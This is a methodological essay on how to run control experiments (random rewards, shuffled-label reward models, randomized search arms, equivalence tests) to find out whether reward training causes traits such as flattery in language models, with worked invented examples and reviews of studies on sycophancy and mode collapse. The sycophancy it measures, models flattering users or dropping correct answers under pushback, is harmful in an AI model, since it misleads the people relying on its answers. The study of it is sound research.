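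In a second experiment, Langevin and colleagues built two tasks on which the models agreed from the start. One used a different target, with similar molecules assigned to each half. The other used one of the original datasets with larger forests and less detailed trees. The large gap between optimization and control scores didn't appear in either task. However, Langevin and colleagues also started the searches from the molecules they had set aside, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random part of a large chemical database. Either the new tasks or the new starting molecules could have prevented the gap, and testing them separately would show how much each contributed.

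The reply undermines the original conclusion but doesn't rule out that the searches exploit quirks, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge. Their prediction of control scores also requires molecules from outside the search that score as high as those the search reaches. No held-out EGFR molecule scored above 0.6, so the data can't show what control score to expect for a generated molecule that scores 0.9.

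The control scores also missed some implausible structures, such as long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which appeared even when all the models agreed. A run with random selection would show whether the generators produce such molecules anyway or whether selecting on the scores makes them more common. Similarly, an experimenter worried about flattery in text has to measure it directly, because two reward models can agree on a score while both reward flattery.

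### Arms for a search experiment

For best-of-n, the base-model and real-search arms are enough once the random arm has passed its software check. An evolutionary loop needs more arms because scores can affect both the choice of parents and the choice of the final answer.

| Arm | Parents | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Single sample | None | The sample itself |
| B. Best of many samples | None | Highest score |
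| C. Random loop | Random | Random |
| D. Scored finish | Random | Highest score |
| E. Scored parents | By score | Random |
| F. Full search | By score | Highest score |

All loops should use the same rewriting prompt and number of rounds. A final answer picked at random should come from the last round. Arm B should sample as many answers as the full search generates.

The drift from A to C comes from rewriting and from any other part of the loop that works without scores. The difference between C and F is the reward-induced drift. Arm D shows how much of this drift the final choice produces by itself, and arm E shows how much the choice of parents produces by itself. These two effects needn't add up to the total, because choosing parents by score changes the answers available for the final choice.

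Comparing B with F shows whether the loop changes the trait more than picking the best of many samples would. If C drifts, repeating it with a different model as the rewriter shows whether the direction of the drift depends on the model. Repeating it with a neutral instruction, such as "rewrite this" instead of "improve this", shows whether the direction depends on the prompt.

If the budget allows only one arm besides A and F, C is usually the best choice. Suppose answers grow by 58 words in F and 40 in C. Unless the new reward actively favors shorter answers, changing the reward could then remove at most about 18 words of the growth, so the developers would do better to start with the rewriting prompt.

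## Making the arms comparable: distance moved, compute, seeds and evaluation

Arms that are meant to differ only in their reward often differ in other ways too. Some of these differences, such as different test prompts, are easy to prevent. Others are consequences of the reward, so removing them also removes part of the reward's effect. The most important of these is how far the model moves from its base.

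### Equal steps or equal distance

Suppose 100 steps of training on a reward model take a policy 12 nats from its base and raise flattery from 20% to 35%. With coin-flip rewards, 100 steps take it only 2 nats away, and flattery reaches 22%. The reward-induced drift, measured as the difference between the arms, is 13 points. But flattery may have stayed low in the coin-flip arm only because the model hardly moved, so the result doesn't rule out a tendency towards flattery in this model and algorithm.

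Training on real and random rewards moves the model at different rates, because random pushes add up more slowly than pushes in a constant direction. When changes in the weights are small, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so over $t$ steps it rises roughly in proportion to $t^2$ under a steady push but only in proportion to $t$ under random ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed roughly quadratic growth when they trained on reward models without a KL penalty.

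By these rough rules, the real arm in the example passed 2 nats at about step 41, and the coin-flip arm would need about 600 steps to reach 12 nats. The experimenter can therefore look up the real arm's earlier checkpoint and extend the coin-flip run. The results might be:

| Reward | Step | Distance from base | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 41 | 2 nats | 26% |
| Reward model | 100 | 12 nats | 35% |
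| Coin flips | 100 | 2 nats | 22% |
| Coin flips | 600 | 12 nats | 31% |

The arms differ by 13 points after 100 steps, but by only 4 points at either distance. In this example, the reward raises flattery mostly by moving the model further, because this model tends to become more flattering as it moves. Any other informative reward would probably also move the model a long way, so replacing the reward model might remove much less than 13 points. A stronger KL penalty or a shorter run might reduce flattery more.

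Matching by distance has its own problem, because the reward affects how far the model moves. The coin-flip model at step 600 has had six times as many updates as the real-reward model at step 100. If the experimenter instead searched many 100-step coin-flip runs for one that had reached 12 nats, that run would be unusual, and its model might have collapsed into repeating itself.

Equal distance also doesn't mean equal opportunity for the trait to change. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can move in ways that raise the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot. Raising flattery from 20% to 35% requires only 0.06 nats if nothing else changes, and raising it to 100% requires 1.61. The coin-flip model moved 2 nats, which was enough for any amount of flattery, but most of that divergence came from other changes.

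Training on real rewards also moves models further than necessary. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward any policy could earn at each KL divergence and compared it with the reward that trained models earned on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the limit, but PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below it at every distance. Much of the 12 nats in the example could therefore be movement that wasn't needed to earn the reward.

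### Plotting the trait against KL

Reporting both comparisons is better than choosing one, and a single graph can show both. The graphs by Gao and colleagues can serve as a template. They trained policies on reward models that had learned from the judgments of a larger reward model, which stood in for people. They plotted both models' scores against KL divergence on a square-root scale. The score used in training kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell.

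The experimenter can plot the trait against distance moved, with one curve per arm and step numbers marked along each curve. The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in the trait at equal distance, and comparing points with the same step number gives the difference at equal steps. If an arm never reaches some distance, its curve should stop short of it, because extrapolating would assume what the experiment is meant to measure.

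Monteiro Paes and colleagues plot every checkpoint of a single run. This takes little extra compute, but neighboring checkpoints share most of their training history, so they are not independent evidence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) instead plots the final checkpoints of separate runs with different KL penalties. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods give much the same curve, because the KL penalty acted like early stopping, but they warn that this could depend on their settings.

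The curves are harder to compare when the arms use different algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, and concluded that KL should not be used to measure optimization across methods. Training the arms for the same number of steps doesn't solve this problem, since in *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) GRPO ended up 2.1 times as far from the reference model as a rival method after the same number of iterations.

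A comparison at one distance can also be unrepresentative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that models with a small KL budget rely more on simple features such as length. At large distances, a reward model may run out of useful information. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the possible gain in true reward depends on the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. In its simplified model, if 1% of all responses are candidates for a given prompt, the upper bound on that gain from 100,000 comparisons stops rising at 7.6 nats. Drift between 7.6 and 12 nats would be more likely to come from the reward model's errors, or from movement unrelated to the reward, than from what people preferred.

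### Compute, length and the spread of scores

Arms with the same number of updates and responses can still use different amounts of compute. If the real reward lengthens answers from 200 tokens to 600, sampling them takes about three times as much compute per step. With equal computing time, the coin-flip arm could then run up to three times as many updates. Matching computing time is fair for comparing two products on a fixed budget, but here it would mix the reward's effect with the effect of extra training.

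Answer length also affects the measurements. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so a policy that differs from its base by 0.01 nats per token is 2 nats away with 200-token answers and 6 nats away with 600-token ones. Longer answers are also more likely to contain any given phrase. If each 100 tokens had a 5% chance of containing a compliment, 10% of the shorter answers would contain one, compared with 26% of the longer ones. Reporting compliments per 1,000 tokens alongside the share of answers that contain one shows whether length explains the difference. Comparing only answers of equal length would have the same weakness as matching by KL, because the reward helped determine which answers are long.

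Reward models can also differ in the spread of their scores. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, which made their plots comparable. Shifting the scores doesn't affect training if the algorithm compares responses with each other, but rescaling them does. Suppose the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 under the real reward model and 0.05 under one trained on shuffled labels. Multiplying the latter by 20 equalizes the optimization pressure but turns trivial preferences into strong ones. The unscaled arm therefore shows what happens when the labels lose their information, while the rescaled arm shows the effect of equal pressure towards an arbitrary target. GRPO normalizes the scores for each prompt, so only the rescaled arm is possible.

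### Measuring every arm in the same way

Two audits from 2025 show that evaluation choices can easily produce apparent effects of training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on mathematics problems, changing only the test setup. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, one more right answer adds 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across runs of the same test with different random seeds. The upper figure is probably the range of scores rather than a standard deviation, because 30 independently sampled answers can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points.

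Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, moved them by up to 8. Running the same test on different computing clusters changed one model's score by up to 8 points. Short limits on answer length lowered scores by cutting answers off. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under standard conditions, using ten seeds for the small tests. Most models made by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed no significant improvement over it, but models trained from Qwen2.5 base models did improve.

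They recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model, which makes sense for finding each model's best score but not for measuring drift, because a change in temperature can change the trait. All arms should use the same decoding settings, preferably including temperature 1. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, can badly distort the measured drift. If a trait depends on one choice between two tokens, a change in one token's probability from 45% to 55% appears as a change from 0% to 100%, while a change from 10% to 40% disappears.

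In the other audit, Chandak and colleagues compared starting scores and found that most of the seven papers they examined had understated the starting model's accuracy. In several cases, the trained model scored below a properly tested starting model. Likely causes of the understated scores included unsuitable prompts and temperatures, short output limits, and programs that failed to find answers in the text. Wu and colleagues likewise found that applying the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models.

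Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. With the higher baseline, Shao and colleagues' final scores would mean gains of only 6.5 points from coin-flip rewards and 14.2 points from rewards for correct answers, though a better evaluation might raise the final scores too.

A wrong baseline does less harm when arms are compared by the difference between their gains, because the starting score cancels. Rewarding correct answers beat coin-flip rewards by 7.7 points whichever baseline is right. The ratio of the gains does depend on the baseline. The gain from coin-flip rewards was 74% of the gain from rewarding correct answers with the lower baseline, but would have been 46% with the higher one.

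A comparison between arms can mislead if the scoring treats their outputs unequally. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared released models from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. It scored the same outputs twice, first with answer-extraction programs copied from public code and then with one that accepts a clearly stated answer either in an answer box or in the text. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain on multiple-choice tests was 22.5 points under the first scoring and 4.0 under the second. The training had mostly taught these models to put their answers in the box. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, format explained almost none of the gain.

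If a real reward teaches a model to put its answer in the box and a coin-flip reward doesn't, the gap between the arms will include this format effect. Researchers who save every output can check for this by rescoring them, without more training. Counting refusals separately also helps, because training can turn abstentions into confident answers, as *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns. The paper also warns that some studies give the trained model and its baseline different evaluation budgets.

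### Choosing a checkpoint

Keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy reintroduces the answer key into a coin-flip arm and can greatly inflate its measured accuracy. If accuracy varies across checkpoints with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 independent checkpoints will on average be 9.3 points above the mean. Neighboring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would always make the coin-flip arm look more as if it had learned something.

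The choice can also create drift in a trait that nobody used for selection. Imagine that Python use varies among those checkpoints with a standard deviation of 6 points and has a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy. Picking the most accurate one then raises Python use by

$$0.8\times6\times1.87\approx9\text{ points},$$

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This is selection in the sense of the Price equation, with the experimenter choosing among checkpoints instead of responses.

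Fixing the number of steps in advance prevents this. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents for machine-learning work, tests the final checkpoint from each of three seeds after 100 updates, without selecting checkpoints by test score. Mao and colleagues likewise compared accuracy after a fixed 500 steps in their runs with random tokens as prompts. If the developers' real pipeline chooses checkpoints by reward, the control arm can use the same rule with its own reward, which amounts to choosing at random when that reward is a coin flip.

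Selecting the best run is sometimes harmless. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried many settings for each training method and reported the best result. This favored the trained models, so it strengthens the finding that they fell short of the theoretical limit. In a null arm, however, selecting the best run would weaken any claim that uninformative rewards caused the change.

### How many runs

The number of independent training runs usually limits a comparison between rewards, because testing one trained model more thoroughly doesn't show what another run would have produced. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test.

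If $n$ runs of one arm have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt n$. Coin-flip runs can be as uneven as those on OLMo-2 checkpoints, so take eight runs with a standard deviation of 30 points:

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt8}=10.6\text{ points}.$$

The 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 25 points either way. If the real arm is equally variable and also has eight runs, the difference has a standard error of 15 points and a 95% confidence interval that extends 32 points either way, so an observed gap of 20 points would be compatible with no effect.

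Using the same prompts in the same order in both arms can reduce the standard error of the difference between them. If paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 15 points to 10.6. The benefit may be small for long runs, because the two policies soon produce different responses.

The average run is a better basis for comparison than the best run, because the best result tends to rise with the number of runs. With a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 30 points, the best of eight runs is on average 43 points above the mean, and the best of three is 25 points above it. Comparing the best of eight coin-flip runs with the best of three real ones would therefore give the coin flips an advantage of about 17 points. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the actual figures would differ, but having more runs would still be an advantage. Plotting every run also shows when most runs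 barely change and one or two change completely, which an average hides.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) calculates how many runs each arm of an experiment needs if runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point difference with the usual 80% probability takes 16 runs, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes about 99. With a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 565.

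The spread between runs has to be measured for each setup. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, three runs of a 32-billion-parameter model had standard deviations of half a point or less. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they were about 0.7 to 1 point. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model with two different rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured how strongly the model's behavior depended on its reasoning. Under one reward, the effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third, and the runs differed from each other more than the two rewards did. Each run was statistically significant by its own test, so a researcher with only one run could have confidently reported either a positive or a negative effect.

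### Showing that an arm did not drift

Many conclusions from control runs depend on showing that a null arm did not drift. A test that finds no significant change is not enough to show this, though researchers often rely on one. If the eight coin-flip runs had an average drift of 4 points, the 95% interval would run from −21 to 29. That result would not be significant, but it would be compatible with more drift than most real rewards produce. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe mistaking missing evidence for evidence of no effect as one of the most widespread errors in scientific papers.

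An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest drift that would matter. The test then assumes that the true drift is at least that large in one direction or the other, and asks whether the data rule out both possibilities. In the common version, known as two one-sided tests, an average drift $\bar d$ passes at the 5% level if

$$-\delta<\bar d-t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar d+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}<\delta,$$

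where $t$ is the 95th percentile of the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. In other words, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely inside the margin.

If the real reward produced 15 points of drift, a margin of 3 points would limit the null arm's drift to a fifth of that. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a true drift of zero, 25 runs would pass this test about 80% of the time. Eight runs with a standard deviation of 30 points would fail at any margin below 20 points, even if their average drift were zero.

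*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) applies the method to separately trained models. In an earlier experiment, Knopov found that two training methods differed by less than 0.006 on a score from 0 to 1, but two runs of each were not enough to show that the methods were equivalent within 0.01. The new analysis shows that the experiment had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence within that margin. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each.

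The experimenter has to set the margin before seeing the results, as Lakens (2017) recommends in *Equivalence Tests*, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. The coin-flip runs with an average drift of 4 points would pass with a margin of 25. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins calculated afterwards as exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects but don't show that smaller ones are negligible. Interpreted this way, the runs make a drift of 25 points or more unlikely but don't rule out a drift of 10.

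With enough runs, an arm can pass an equivalence test and still show statistically significant drift. If 100 coin-flip runs had an average drift of 1 point and a standard deviation of 3, the 90% interval would run from 0.5 to 1.5 points, which excludes zero but is well within a 3-point margin.

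## Reading the results together: a worked attribution

In this invented experiment, a developer trains a chat model, Model A, against a reward model and notices that more of its answers open with flattery, such as praise for the user's question. The developer repeats the training with four other rewards. All arms use the same prompts, number of updates and final test, and each figure averages enough runs to make random variation negligible.

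| Reward | Answers that open with flattery | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20% | |
| Constant | 20% | 0 points |
| Coin flips | 23% | 3 points |
| Reward models trained on shuffled labels | 26% | 3 points |
| Length alone | 31% | 5 points |
| Real reward model | 38% | 7 points |

Flattery rose by 18 points under the real reward. It stayed at 20% under the constant reward, so there is no sign of a changed test or a forgotten term in the objective.

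The 3-point drift under coin flips occurred even though the reward carried no information. It could come from a feature of the algorithm, Model A's existing habits, or both together. Before attributing it to the algorithm, the developer should run another coin-flip arm with clipping turned off and check whether flattery stays at 20%.

Going from coin flips to shuffled labels adds another 3 points of drift. This drift is reward-induced, because a reward model trained on shuffled labels consistently scores some responses higher than others. However, the annotators' judgments can't have caused it.

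It makes more sense to compare the length arm with the coin-flip arm than with the shuffled-label arm. The coin-flip comparison shows that rewarding length alone is enough to add 8 points. The 5-point difference between the shuffled-label and length arms is hard to interpret because a length reward is not a shuffled reward model with a preference for length added.

The remaining 7 points are the effect of using the real reward model instead of the length reward. The real scores reflect accuracy, tone and anything else the annotators cared about, as well as their taste for flattery, so the 7 points can't be attributed to flattery alone.

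The comparisons with the real arm are the most useful to the developer. Replacing the real reward with coin flips removes 15 points, which is the reward-induced drift. Randomizing the human labels removes 12 points.

### Why the steps are not shares of blame

The steps add up to 18 points only because each one starts where the previous one ended, so any other intermediate arms would give the same total. If the developer had added an arm with a reward for general helpfulness, and flattery had reached 34% in that arm, the last step would have been 4 points instead of 7, even though the real reward was the same.

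The more meaningful differences add up to 23 points, although the total is only 18. The human labels account for 12 points, a length reward produces 8, and 3 appear even when the reward carries no information. These effects can overlap. If annotators preferred long answers, for example, rewarding agreement with their labels also rewards length.

Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. Without smoking, the rate in the last group would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of that group's cases. Without alcohol, the rate would fall to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The two percentages add up to more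 than 100% because some cases required both smoking and alcohol.

Rothman and Greenland also describe a dispute in which this mattered. Government scientists had estimated that exposure at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages due to other causes, such as smoking, diet and alcohol, and argued that much less than 40% was left for work. The developer would make the same mistake by reasoning that length explains 8 points of the flattery, so other preferences can explain at most 10.

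The Shapley value turns such effects into shares that add up to the total, but it is one of many ways to do so. According to Weitze (2025), a causal decomposition gives each cause its individual effect plus some share of the joint effect, and there is no single agreed way to choose that share. In the cancer example, smoking alone adds 3 cases, alcohol alone adds 2, and the combination adds 6 more, so smoking's part of the 11 extra cases could be anything from 3 to 9.

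The length arm also doesn't measure how much flattery would fall if the real reward model's preference for length were fixed. If flattery still reached 35% after that fix, the fix would have lowered it by 3 points, not 8.

### The same reward on another model

The developer now trains Model B, which has a different base, on the same real reward. Flattery rises from 5% to 6%.

A rise of 1 point looks tiny next to 18, but Model B also started much lower, so log-odds give a fairer comparison. In Model A, training multiplied the odds of flattery by

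$$\frac{0.38/0.62}{0.20/0.80}=2.45,\qquad \ln 2.45=0.90.$$

The same push would have taken Model B to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 2.45=0.129,\qquad \frac{0.129}{1+0.129}=11.4\%.$$

Model B reached only 6%, a push of 0.19. The effect of training on this reward therefore depends on the base model, and the lower starting rate doesn't fully explain the difference.

The formulas in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggest where else to look. For a single prompt, an ideal optimizer changes the share $p$ of flattering answers to $p'$, where

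$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's answers with and without flattery. The ratio $m_1/m_0$ doesn't depend on how common flattery is, but on what the flattering answers are like compared with the others. If Model B's compliments are clumsy, the reward model may score those answers barely higher than the rest.

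Averaging over prompts can also make an equal push look smaller. If Model B flatters users half the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the others, a push of 0.90 raises flattery from 50% to 71% on that tenth, but only from 5% to 7.1% overall. Training also has fewer chances to reinforce a rarer trait, because the trait appears in fewer samples.

Model B also needs its own coin-flip arm. If flattery rises to 6% there as well, the information in the real reward added nothing.

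Rothman and Greenland's example of yellow shanks, a trait of certain chickens, shows how two careful observers can reach opposite conclusions. The trait requires both the right genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds white corn, concludes that the diet causes it. Similarly, a laboratory that tests many rewards on Model A will tend to blame the reward for drift, and one that tests a single reward on many models will tend to blame the base model.

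### What each control can support

The table lists the conclusions each control allows. Finding no drift counts as evidence only if there were enough runs to rule out a drift large enough to matter.

| Control | What it keeps | What it takes away | If the trait still drifts | If it doesn't | Commonest misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base model | Weights | Training | The measurement changed | The measurement is stable | Using a baseline from a different prompt |
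| Constant reward | Model, prompts, software | Differences in score | There is a bug or a hidden term | The software passes this check | Blaming the reward for all drift in the real arm |
| KL-only run | Model, prompts, penalty | Reward | The penalty's gradient is wrong or noisy | The penalty isn't moving the model | Treating it as a test of the reward |
| Retraining on unfiltered samples | Model, number of answers kept | Selection by score | Copying, decoding or chance contributes | Selection was needed | Sampling at a low temperature |
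| Coin flips | Model, prompts, algorithm | All information in the reward | Some drift needs no information | The drift needed information | Reporting the best run or checkpoint |
| Fixed random reward | The same, plus a stable target | The meaning of the scores | Pressure towards arbitrary targets can be enough | Such pressure wasn't enough | Relying on one draw of the scores |
| Shuffled-label reward model | Reward model's design, starting weights and texts | Human judgments | Something besides the judgments contributes | The judgments were needed | Treating one shuffled model as neutral |
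| Placebo objective | Optimization pressure | The suspected ingredient | The ingredient isn't needed for that much drift | The placebo's own target isn't enough | Assuming that the placebo is unrelated to the trait |
| Changed base model | Reward, prompts, algorithm | The original model | The drift doesn't require that model | The reward isn't enough by itself | Crediting one of many differences between the models |
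| Search with random choices | Generator, rewriting prompt, rounds | Scores | Sampling or rewriting contributes | The scores were needed | Leaving scores in the archive or the prompt |

Each conclusion applies to the model, prompts and settings that the experimenter tested. Two well-known claims about real models show how easily a conclusion can go further than its evidence.

### A loss of variety blamed on RLHF

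*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, Conjecture, 2022) compared two OpenAI models, davinci and text-davinci-002. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer each time, often assigning the next token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. The essay's original title attributed this loss of variety, or "mode collapse", to RLHF.

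Janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, according to the follow-up analysis *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. In a correction to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus recalls discussing the behavior with dozens of people over several months, none of whom challenged the assumption that the model was trained with RLHF. RLHF also seemed a likely explanation because reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied.

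The comparison showed that the two models behaved differently, but it couldn't show that RLHF was responsible, because neither model was a version of the other with only RLHF added or removed. Even davinci was a doubtful baseline, since text-davinci-002 belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, whose base model was code-davinci-002.

The correction doesn't rule out human feedback as the cause of the lost variety, however, because fine-tuning on highly rated samples selects outputs by human ratings even without reinforcement learning. OpenAI could have tested this by fine-tuning another copy on the same number of samples chosen at random.

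The correction doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause in other models either. The essay also describes an OpenAI summarization model that was trained too long against a reward model. Its summaries followed one peculiar template, with recurring misspellings.

The follow-up analysis found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model. A commenter on the same post had the opposite impression, ranking text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, as the least varied of the three. Comparing released models can't settle whether RLHF is responsible, because the models may also differ in training data and starting weights.

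### Sycophancy in models without RLHF

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested Anthropic models with different amounts of RLHF training, including none. In each question, a fictional user described their background and opinions, then asked the model to choose between two positions. Larger models sided with the user more often, and the amount of RLHF made little difference.

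This supports the narrow conclusion that these models did not need RLHF to agree with a user's stated opinion. It doesn't show that RLHF never causes sycophancy, or that all base models behave this way.

Not all base models tend to side with the user. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, tested OpenAI's models on one of Anthropic's question sets. The base model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time, close to chance. A reader pointed out that the prompt lacked a few words Anthropic had used, but adding them raised the figure only to 56.7%. A different way of scoring the answers didn't explain the gap from Anthropic's results either.

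The model text-davinci-002 was clearly sycophantic, even though OpenAI had not trained it with RLHF. These results fit the narrow conclusion that RLHF isn't necessary for sycophancy, but they contradict the idea that pretraining alone always makes large models sycophantic.

A later study separates two behaviors that researchers often call sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions. They first measured how far a model's own answer was ahead of a particular other option:

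$$\text{lead}=\ln\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{other option})}.$$

They then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and measured how much it reduced the lead. They call this reduction the push. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

A fall in the rate of switching can therefore mean that a model has become more certain rather than less open to influence. If a base model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a particular wrong one 30%, its lead is 0.69, and a push of 1 reverses it. If training changes these figures to 95% and 2%, the lead becomes 3.86, and the same push no longer changes its preferred answer.

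When the suggestion came before the question, every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and a professor's opinion moved it more than an unreliable stranger's. A control sentence that merely mentioned one of the options had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement, so much of the apparent deference was a response to seeing the option's letter.

The result was different when the user pushed back after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models the team could measure mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two were equally certain. In Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, supervised fine-tuning produced the highest rate of abandoned answers, and preference training then lowered it.

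Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining and that giving way to pushback comes from later training. This helps reconcile Perez and colleagues' results with studies of pushback. It doesn't explain why OpenAI's base models gave a different result on Perez and colleagues' questions, which involved no pushback.

Huang and Cai (2026) complicate the account further in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that yielding to pushback usually began before post-training. They tested this with moral questions and wrote the model's first verdict themselves. The user then disagreed, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark.

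The neutral remark was an important control because, at the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the verdict 46% of the time even when the user applied no pressure. An opposing opinion added 24 percentage points. That added effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the next stage, when instruction data entered the training mix. The resulting base model had therefore already learned from instructions and answers, so we can't infer from its behavior what ordinary web text alone would have produced.

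### Comparing stages and changing the labels

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on checkpoints from each training stage of three open models. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

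Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions was 72.1% in the base model, 84.8% after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training. Fine-tuning contributed 12.7 points of the 19.9-point rise, and preference training contributed 7.2, or 36%. The fine-tuned score is 92% of the final score, but this ratio is not fine-tuning's share of the rise, because it includes agreement already present in the base model. On a test of pushback, SmolLM3's fine-tuned checkpoint had 111% of the later score, even though it was less sycophantic than the base model.

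The measured drift also depends on which checkpoint is used as the starting point. SmolLM3 scored 65.9% on that test after pretraining, 24.5% after mid-training and 53.4% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore raised sycophancy by 28.9 points from the mid-training checkpoint, but the fine-tuned model still scored 12.5 points lower than the pretrained one.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a training stage's effect as the difference between the finished model and the model that would exist without that stage's updates. For the last stage, this is the change from before the stage to after it. That comparison isn't enough for an earlier stage, because skipping the stage would also change the model that later stages act on. The paper estimates these effects without retraining by adding up the approximate effects of single updates, which leaves out interactions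 between them.

Even a correct estimate of a whole stage's effect doesn't show that the reward caused it. In Yang and colleagues' results, the largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came during the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Repeating that stage with rewards assigned by coin flip would show how much of the rise depended on the information in the rewards.

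An experiment on the same model's preference stage comes closer to such a control. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer under pushback. The rate was about 12% after fine-tuning. It rose to 35% after DPO on pairs that labeled a large Qwen model's responses as better than a small one's. DPO on the same prompts and responses with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%.

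This is strong evidence that the labels mattered, because nothing else differed between the two runs. The data did not obviously reward sycophancy. About 6% of both the preferred and the rejected responses agreed with the user, and when only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to the large Qwen model, which was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one and seems to have passed this on through many small differences in its responses.

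Preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. Tülu 3's original preference data slightly lowered it, but when the team replaced the responses in that data with ones from the same two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.
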